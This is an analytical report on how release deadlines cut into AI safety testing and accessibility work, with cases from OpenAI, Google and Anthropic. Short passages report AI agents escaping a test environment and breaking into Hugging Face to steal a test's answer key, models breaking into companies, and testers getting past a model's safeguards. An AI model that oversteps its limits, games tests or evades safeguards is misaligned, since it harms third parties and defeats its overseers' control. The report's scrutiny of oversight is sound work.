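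Better measures are hard to find. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Most said one of their biggest challenges was the lack of metrics that capture the true impact of responsible AI work, and some thought misleading metrics were a greater threat than missing ones. Accessibility has the same problem. An engineer who earned a bonus for passing an automated scan could add a description to every picture without checking that any of the descriptions matched the pictures.

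Safety work is not easy for developers to reward, even though tests of frontier models produce many measurements, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A refusal rate describes the model under test conditions, and nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had the same trouble when they tried to justify their budgets by pointing to harms that had not occurred.

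### Specialists arrive late

A plan can omit accessibility work before any feature runs late. *How Accessibility Practitioners Promote the Creation of Accessible Products in Large Companies* (Azenkot, Hanley and Baker, 2021) draws on interviews with 30 practitioners at 13 companies in 2018 and 2019. It examines how they spread their expertise through their companies and reports no findings about deadlines. But several practitioners described gaps in specifications, the documents in which designers tell developers what to build. A specification might describe what happens when a customer clicks the "Pay" button with a mouse but leave out the keyboard, and some developers then guessed what to build. A practitioner at another company said that engineers did only what they were instructed to do, so they didn't build anything the specification left out.

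The practitioners responded by moving accessibility work earlier in development. One said that central accessibility teams often start in a company's engineering division and later move to design, where they can influence a product from the beginning. Others built accessibility into the shared library of buttons and form fields that designers use to build pages. A designer who picks a ready-made card field gets most of its accessibility without extra work. At one company, the programming software also reminded developers to add a label when they used a component that needed one.

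One practitioner, whose team held a separate accessibility review of each design, said the company's own studies had found 40% to 50% fewer issues to fix later. This is one person's recollection, and the figure is for issues, not hours, but it gives some idea of the possible benefit. If early review halved the 20 hours of accessibility work in the checkout example, the page would need 10 hours of work, with 8 hours left after the overrun. The shortfall would be 2 hours instead of 12, not counting the time spent on the review.

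Starting early doesn't help if accessibility still gets only the leftover time. Suppose the team divides its 100 hours into four weeks, each with 20 hours for features and 5 for accessibility, and the features overrun by 15% every week. Features then take 23 hours a week and leave 2 for accessibility, which gets 8 hours in total, the same as before. Shared components help more because they remove work from the schedule. Specifications help by making the keyboard controls part of the feature, so the developer can't call the feature finished without them.

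Responsible-AI staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues also reported that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before deploying it, which led to a scramble. They had better experiences with products still at the idea stage, when a suggestion could change the project's direction. One interviewee thought that most of the annoyance at ethics reviews came from hearing major suggestions so late.

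One of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants said that, in the vast majority of cases, product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end. The participant therefore concentrated on fixes that the team could still make and spent less time recommending slower ones, such as collecting new data. This was sensible, but a company that measures the loss by counting rejected recommendations will miss the ones that its specialists no longer make.

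In the clearest accessibility case in Moharana and colleagues' study, a voice product lacked the captions that the company's accessibility rules required. A manager said "everyone went into a panic" when they found out. The researchers present this as an example of what aggressive launch schedules or gaps in staffing can cause. But the manager blamed the lack of an accessibility representative who could have reminded people, so the case is better evidence about late consultation than about deadlines. She did that job unofficially for six months. She wrote accessibility into the product's requirements, borrowed testers from another team and kept raising the subject until the company found more resources for it.

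Starting the work earlier, or "shifting left", only partly solves the problem for frontier models. A developer can write a label at the same time as the form, but nobody can test a model's abilities before training has produced them. AI developers can prepare safeguards in advance and have early versions tested, as OpenAI did when SecureBio examined an early version of Astra. But further training can change how a model behaves, so someone also has to test a version close to the one customers will get. That testing comes near the end, so an overrun can still cut into it however early the other work begins.

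### A repair becomes a delay

When a specialist finds a fault in the last week before a launch, asking whether to delay can be risky. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his former company. He left because he expected to be the one who would have to tell teams to stop a launch, without protection or, in his view, enough seniority to make that decision. A former engineer elsewhere said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of a colleague's launch.

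Measuring a problem is much easier than getting it fixed. Ahlawat and colleagues explain that measurement doesn't interfere with a product team's goals, while a fix often does. In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team saw this function as an exciting selling point and refused to reduce it, but eventually accepted stricter limits on other parts of the system.

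Product teams sometimes choose a quick patch so a launch can go ahead. Before public demonstrations of some important products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that applied everywhere. The list broke other systems at the company, which suggests that nobody had tested it properly. Even a patch that works may not fix the cause, such as a fault in the training data.

Delays also cause problems, mostly for people other than the specialists. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought their role was to supply information and let others decide. The scientist with the three-month deadline was frustrated by how product teams compromised on ethics, but agreed that product managers should have the final say, because a model also has to be useful to customers and affordable to run.

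A release gate makes the team justify launching with a fault, so the specialist doesn't have to justify a delay. At the company that Moharana and colleagues studied, a product must meet minimum accessibility guidelines before launch, and a team that wants an exemption needs approval from senior leaders. The gate works only for faults that someone checks for. A safety analyst there said that for certain launches the responsible-AI reviewers hadn't asked whether the product worked with a screen reader. It was also unclear which faults should block a launch.

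Smith and colleagues' survey suggests that written rules matter most for demanding work. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, those odds would mean that about 43% of those with one did, which is nearly nine times the rate rather than 14 times. The survey can't show that the policies caused the testing, since an employer that takes the matter seriously may introduce both. Many of the respondents may only have used AI tools in their work, so the result is weak evidence about companies that train models.

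### Deferral and the growing backlog

When a fix would delay the launch, teams can compromise by scheduling it for a later version. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants negotiated plans that spread fixes over several releases. Companies with formal reviews required essential changes before the release but could give changes that took longer a lower priority. Moharana and colleagues describe a similar practice in accessibility, where exemptions from the company's guidelines are usually temporary.

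It can be reasonable to defer some work, because no team can foresee every problem with a new kind of product. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants argued that it was better to see how people used the product than to be overly cautious. But staff who worked on generative AI at different companies also said that their companies had known about some of the problems that made the news after a release and had not prioritized them.

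Deferred work competes for time with the next release, which has its own deadline and features. Suppose the checkout team carries over its 12 missing hours of accessibility work. The next version again has 80 hours of features and 20 of new accessibility work, and the features again overrun by 15%. The team has 8 hours for accessibility and now needs 32, so the backlog grows to 24 hours. After five releases it reaches 60 hours, three times what the team sets aside for accessibility in a whole release. In practice it would probably be larger, since late repairs take longer.

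A promised repair may also be lost if it depends on an understanding between two people and either one leaves. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months because his company reorganised so often, and he couldn't find out what his predecessors had tried. The manager of the voice product without captions had found an accessibility expert who seemed able to help, but lost that contact to a reorganisation and layoffs.

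### A quiet release makes the next deferral easier

What a team sees after launch is a poor test of whether deferring accessibility work caused problems, because the people affected may be missing from the team's feedback and data. A data scientist told Moharana and colleagues that a voice product probably wouldn't work for people with speech disabilities, who then wouldn't be able to give feedback about it. Another data scientist left some speech recordings out of an analysis because they were unintelligible. A colleague thought the recordings probably came from people with speech disabilities, but nobody confirmed this.

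Serious failures may be rare even with a dangerous AI model. If each release has a 1 in 50 chance of a disaster, there is about an 82% chance that ten releases will pass without one (0.98¹⁰). If the chance is 1 in 1,000, that figure is about 99%. Ten releases without a disaster are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is the smaller one, although they may feel like a strong record to the people involved.

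Responsible-AI staff say that companies do respond to visible trouble. Rakova and colleagues found that most organisations acted only under outside pressure, above all from damaging press coverage. Some practitioners tried to create this pressure in advance by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had more control over products during a crisis, and some of the measures they introduced remained in place afterwards. Specialists therefore probably lose some influence during a long period without trouble, though neither study followed a company long enough to observe this.

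In a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called a stronger version of this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold could cause the seals to fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, because the organisation had gradually changed its idea of what counted as normal.

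Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are exposed to the same process. They compare *Challenger* with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and identify four conditions that came before these disasters:

| Condition | Example from a past disaster | Proposed counterpart in AI |
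|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Repeated delays to the shuttle's launch | Competition between developers and between countries |
| False assurance from past success | Safe flights despite damaged seals | Good test results and earlier releases without a catastrophe |
| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Informal workarounds at the nuclear plant | Safety teams that work apart from product teams and leaders |
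| Weakened independent oversight | Boeing staff who did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers that write and apply their own safety frameworks |

This is an argument by analogy, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't proof. They chose three organisations that had failed, so their cases can't show how often organisations under the same conditions avoid disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it covered, including aviation and healthcare, but the review collected studies that had applied the idea, so this result is unsurprising. Barkett and colleagues add that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, although they doubt that awareness is enough.

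Accessibility fits part of the analogy well. Barkett and colleagues worry that because AI has no mature safety standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. Accessibility has a mature standard, WCAG, but most home pages still fail to meet it, so a clear written standard evidently doesn't prevent an industry from getting used to breaking it. The comparison with disasters is weaker, because an inaccessible checkout page harms someone on the first day and no disaster follows that would force the company to investigate.

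Barkett and colleagues propose testing their claim about AI against successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. If developers are learning, changes to the rules should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, the rules should become more permissive over time, and the changes should follow moves by competitors.

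## When have AI developers put a release ahead of safety work?

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest case. The company compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date, and a member of the team responsible later admitted that this was "just not the best way to do it". Most other cases are weaker, either because they depend on anonymous sources or because the developer published its safety report late but may have finished the tests on time.

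A company's own admission is the best evidence that it put a release ahead of safety work, because companies rarely gain by admitting this. A published document, or the absence of a promised one, is nearly as good evidence of what happened, but it seldom shows why. Named witnesses risk their reputations, and readers can consider what they were in a position to know. With anonymous sources, readers have to trust the reporter's judgement.

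### GPT-4o: one week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. Three anonymous people told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted by the Sun Journal, that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

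A representative of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, gave a more favourable account. He said he had realised in April that time would be tight and had agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests before the model was ready and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as it was, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that the group would have limited time for this work.

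The representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had initially withheld some multimedia features to continue safety work. Held also said the company would allow more time in future.

Both sides, including OpenAI, therefore agree that the launch date determined how long the tests took, but they disagree about whether this made the tests worse. The fallback plan supports OpenAI, because it let the company respond to a bad result without missing its date. An online shop could do the same by keeping its old checkout form until the new one works with a screen reader. But the plan would have helped only if the testers could find a serious problem within a week and the advisers had time to understand it. The staff who complained had expected GPT-4o to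 pass, so they were objecting to how OpenAI treated the tests and did not allege that it had released a dangerous model.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, made a similar complaint on the record. In a podcast interview, he said safety work was repeatedly "rushed and not very solid" so that a new product could ship on time. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, so he was presumably describing earlier products. His account is some evidence that GPT-4o was not the only product whose safety work was rushed, but the Post's report doesn't specify which products he meant.

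### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI days after the GPT-4o launch. He had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how people might control future AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (computing power). According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". Leike had direct knowledge as a senior leader, but in these statements he didn't identify any particular test that OpenAI had cut short.

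The complaint about computing power is more specific. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to this. OpenAI gave the team a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget and routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The company didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

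The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 5% a year for four years or a little at first and most of it at the end. If OpenAI had spread the 20% evenly, the team would have received about 4% in its roughly ten months (20% × 10/48). OpenAI could therefore have provided far less than 20% by May 2024 without breaking the promise. The repeated refusals are better evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to keep it. The company then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members.

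Five of the sources said access to chips got worse after November 2023, when the board briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said access had been a problem from the start. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win its share of chips. The responsible-AI staff in the interview studies also lacked influence when no vice-president would support them.

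In a public response to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving as new models raised the stakes. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a defensible choice about which safety work to do, but their response came in the same month as the hurried tests of GPT-4o.

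Superalignment's research had no launch date, so a deadline can't have displaced it the way a late feature displaces the labels on a checkout form. Kahn also doesn't say what OpenAI used the chips for instead. The case is evidence that a public promise didn't protect safety research when computing power was scarce, but only weak evidence that OpenAI put a release ahead of that research.

### o3: days instead of months

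In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. One person involved with o3, which OpenAI was about to release, said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes the same person: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

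OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can shorten some tests without weakening them. If a test consists of asking a model 10,000 fixed questions and grading the answers, running a hundred copies of the model at once gives the same result in a hundredth of the time. Automation helps less when people have to work out what to look for. Someone familiar with the GPT-4 tests said the testing revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months.

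To see how much time might matter, suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a particular danger each day and take 60 days on average. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is about 95% for 180 days and 11% for 7 days. If automation made the search ten times as fast, their chance in 7 days would rise to about 69%, still well below the slower testers' chance in 180 days. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its automation speeds up the search for unexpected dangers.

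The sources had two other complaints that automation doesn't address. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on relevant material, can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company's safety report for a newer model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini. If OpenAI skipped a test it had promised, its testing was less thorough, even if automation made it faster.

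The other complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before training has finished. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on these and then release a different version. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it described its methods openly.

Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and OpenAI's reply supports what they said about the amount of time. A published document also shows that the fine-tuning results are missing. The claim that competition caused the cuts has less support, because it depends on anonymous people's beliefs about their leaders' reasons.

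### Late and missing safety reports

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a system card. In 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all major new models more powerful than existing ones. It made similar promises to the G7 later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April 2025 a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

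Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. On 28 April, it added a mention of outside testers to the card without naming them, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter.

In April, Fortune reported that Google had called the charge that it broke its commitments "inaccurate". After the lawmakers' letter, Google said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, run "rigorous safety checks" on its models. In the statement, quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), Google didn't specify whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release.

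The argument was partly about what counts as a release. Google had described the March version as a preview and planned the full technical report for the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because people can misuse a publicly available model even if the company calls it a preview.

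Publicly recorded dates confirm that Google released the model before its report. Google delayed the report, but nobody has produced evidence that it shortened the tests. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed growing pressure on companies to be faster and to be first, but she was commenting from outside the company. Google may have been in a hurry, or it may have given the paperwork a low priority. Either way, for three weeks outsiders had little way to check its assurance that the tests had gone well.

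Other developers had similar lapses that year. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after it launched. Safety researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as short and lacking in detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many tests. This omission was a deliberate policy rather than a missed deadline, and it showed a weakness in promises that cover only a company's most capable models, since the company decides which models those are.

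### Cases from 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as part of an effort to regain its lead over competitors such as Anthropic. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI released the model without the extra safeguards this rating required against the model acting in ways its developers didn't intend.

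OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported, and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. It had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

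Outsiders can compare the framework with the system card because both are public, and OpenAI has admitted the ambiguity. It is less certain that the company put speed first, because no witness has claimed that the extra safeguards would have delayed the launch. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. In this case, at least, OpenAI wrote an unclear rule and then adopted the reading that allowed the release.

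Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a more general admission in July, when Heidecke left and the company put its safety teams under the head of research. In a memo to staff, which WIRED obtained, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". As a result, he wrote, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The memo is good evidence that OpenAI's managers think shorter cycles make safety work harder, but Chen didn't write that the company had skipped or shortened any test.

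According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Accessibility teams have moved from engineering into design for the same reason. The article reports that the main objection is that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and so less power to delay a product. A company can involve its safety team earlier while weakening the team's power to block a release.

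The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had carried out a second reorganisation at the end of July, disbanding its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web, which added it to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it still had specialists in biological, cyber and other risks, all reporting to its head of safety. Neither account shows that OpenAI did less testing afterwards.

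In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, staff at several companies signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

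The open letter from frontier lab employees isn't evidence that any developer cut safety work to meet a release date. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and it contains no complaint about a launch, a deadline or a shortened test. It mentions releases only when referring to existing work on monitoring them. The signatories write that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on their own, but they mean the pace at which AI improves. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

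Some signatories came closer to the subject in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected more dangerous models "every couple of weeks" and worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who works outside the companies, interpreted the letter as a complaint that competition was pushing developers to release products faster than they could control them. Many signatories may share that view, but they didn't state it in the letter.

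In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes this from an essay that came out three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Pachocki was warning about the speed of future development, not admitting that Astra had come out too early.

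Some of the worst failures of 2026 did not involve a release. Anthropic's models broke into three companies while running without the monitoring used on its public versions, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI telling reporters that models used inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". A safety check required for release can't prevent harm from a model that the company uses internally before the check.

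### What staff testimony can replace

None of these cases rests on a survey of safety staff like the surveys of accessibility professionals. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 poll in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer was 5%, but a researcher's fear of AI is weak evidence of whether an employer leaves enough time for tests.

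People who leave a company can provide details that a survey would miss, such as how decisions were made and who turned down a request for chips. A survey respondent who ticks "inadequate prioritisation" doesn't explain what happened, whereas the sources on GPT-4o described one release, a week of tests and a party, each of which OpenAI could confirm or dispute.

These accounts can't show how common the problem is. If ten of a developer's 200 safety staff resign and complain that it rushes its tests, the other 190 may be content, or 150 of them may agree with the ten but want to keep their jobs. The respondents to Parthasarathy and colleagues' survey also chose to take part, but they included the 48% who reported equal or higher priority, whereas contented AI safety staff have little reason to call a journalist.

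Comparisons between companies are just as uncertain. Most of the reported cases concern OpenAI, which may have rushed more often than its competitors or may only have more staff who talk to reporters. Even the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are hard to compare. By one count on the day it appeared, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division. But signing was presumably easier at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed.

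A former employee's job also affects what their criticism is evidence of. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where Coxon had worked earlier, was "acting responsibly". Coxon had researched how to train models, so this was informed testimony about the race between developers but not a tester's account of rushed testing. Two current employees publicly supported parts of it. One of them, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building AI despite the danger because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

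Staff who leave may also have strong reasons to keep quiet. In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company and allowed it to take back their vested shares if they did. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing the paperwork. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for protection from retaliation. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and had an anonymous hotline, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

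Others have described limits on what they could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI faced a "chilling effect". Miles Brundage, who also left that year, gave publishing constraints as one reason, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Other staff's silence is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

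### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which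 a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information it says they mishandled.

The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied leaking any and called the dismissals "pretextual".

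Wang was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says the company had given Wang this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. It says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The letter also denies that any of the three leaked information for a news article about OpenAI's ability to monitor its new models.

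Outsiders can't settle the dispute. The three different explanations might mean that OpenAI was looking for excuses, or that the researchers had broken the rules in different ways. The researchers have given their names and a fairly detailed account, while OpenAI has made a general accusation without publishing evidence. But an employer may have legitimate reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct.

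Neither account involves a release that OpenAI put ahead of safety work. The three were worried about outside auditors' access, the company's ability to monitor its models, and whether staff could still speak openly. They write in their letter that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that colleagues now have to guess what is allowed. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, which included setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

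Staff might become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because they know it dismissed three colleagues but don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. An employee who thinks a test was too short might decide not to discuss it with an outside evaluator or a reporter. If reports of rushed testing became rarer after October 2026, it would be hard to tell whether OpenAI was testing more carefully or its employees were talking less.

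## How long do outside testers get before an AI model is released?

Outside testers usually get between three days and three weeks with a new AI model before its release, judging by the periods developers and testers have published. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends at least four working weeks in most cases. Access periods are easier to compare than former staff's complaints, because they don't depend on who is willing to talk to a reporter.

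### The published periods

Most of the figures below come from Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list he compiled with an AI model, then spot-checked and corrected. He advises readers to check the original documents, which the list quotes. The last row comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The testers include CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

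| Model | Release | Outside tester | Published period | Working days (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 or 15 |
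| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
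| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI reported how long METR had access to GPT-4.5 (seven days), while METR reported how long its evaluation of GPT-5 took (three weeks). OpenAI and METR gave different figures for o3, and Chen's list doesn't explain why. A tester who receives a model seven days before launch may have less than seven days to test it.

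Some periods are too vague for the table. Google wrote only that outside groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Outside experts tested GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, yet OpenAI squeezed its own tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Both were possible because the experts worked with a series of unfinished versions, so their early start doesn't show that anyone had long with the final one.

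### The standard of 20 business days

Chen quotes a passage from the EU's voluntary code, published in July 2025, that gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models) and most testing methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the same year, describes 20 business days as "often necessary", but only for substantially new systems.

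Only GPT-5 may have met the recommended 20 working days. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 20 weekdays later. But Chen couldn't establish whether METR kept its access until the release, and METR's active work took only three weeks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15% of the recommended time.

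Some of the short periods don't breach the standard. The first five rows of the table predate the code, and "most" allows exceptions, plausibly including small updates to models that testers already know. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the dangers it was examining, partly based on its earlier work on GPT-5, so two weeks may have been enough.

### What testers can do in a week

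A few days can be enough to find a serious weakness. Shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the final version. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that the institute took a few hours to get past the safeguards for single questions about finding software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to multi-step malicious tasks.

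It is harder to show that a model has no serious weakness than to find one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They can run public benchmarks, try known jailbreaks and reuse their own tests. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, build the software that lets it attempt longer tasks, or repeat a test that failed.

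Anthropic, for example, gave Apollo one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. That left at most 12 days, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than this for testing. According to the system card, which Chen quotes, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Giving none was probably more informative than reporting on whatever tests Apollo had ready, which readers might have taken as approval.

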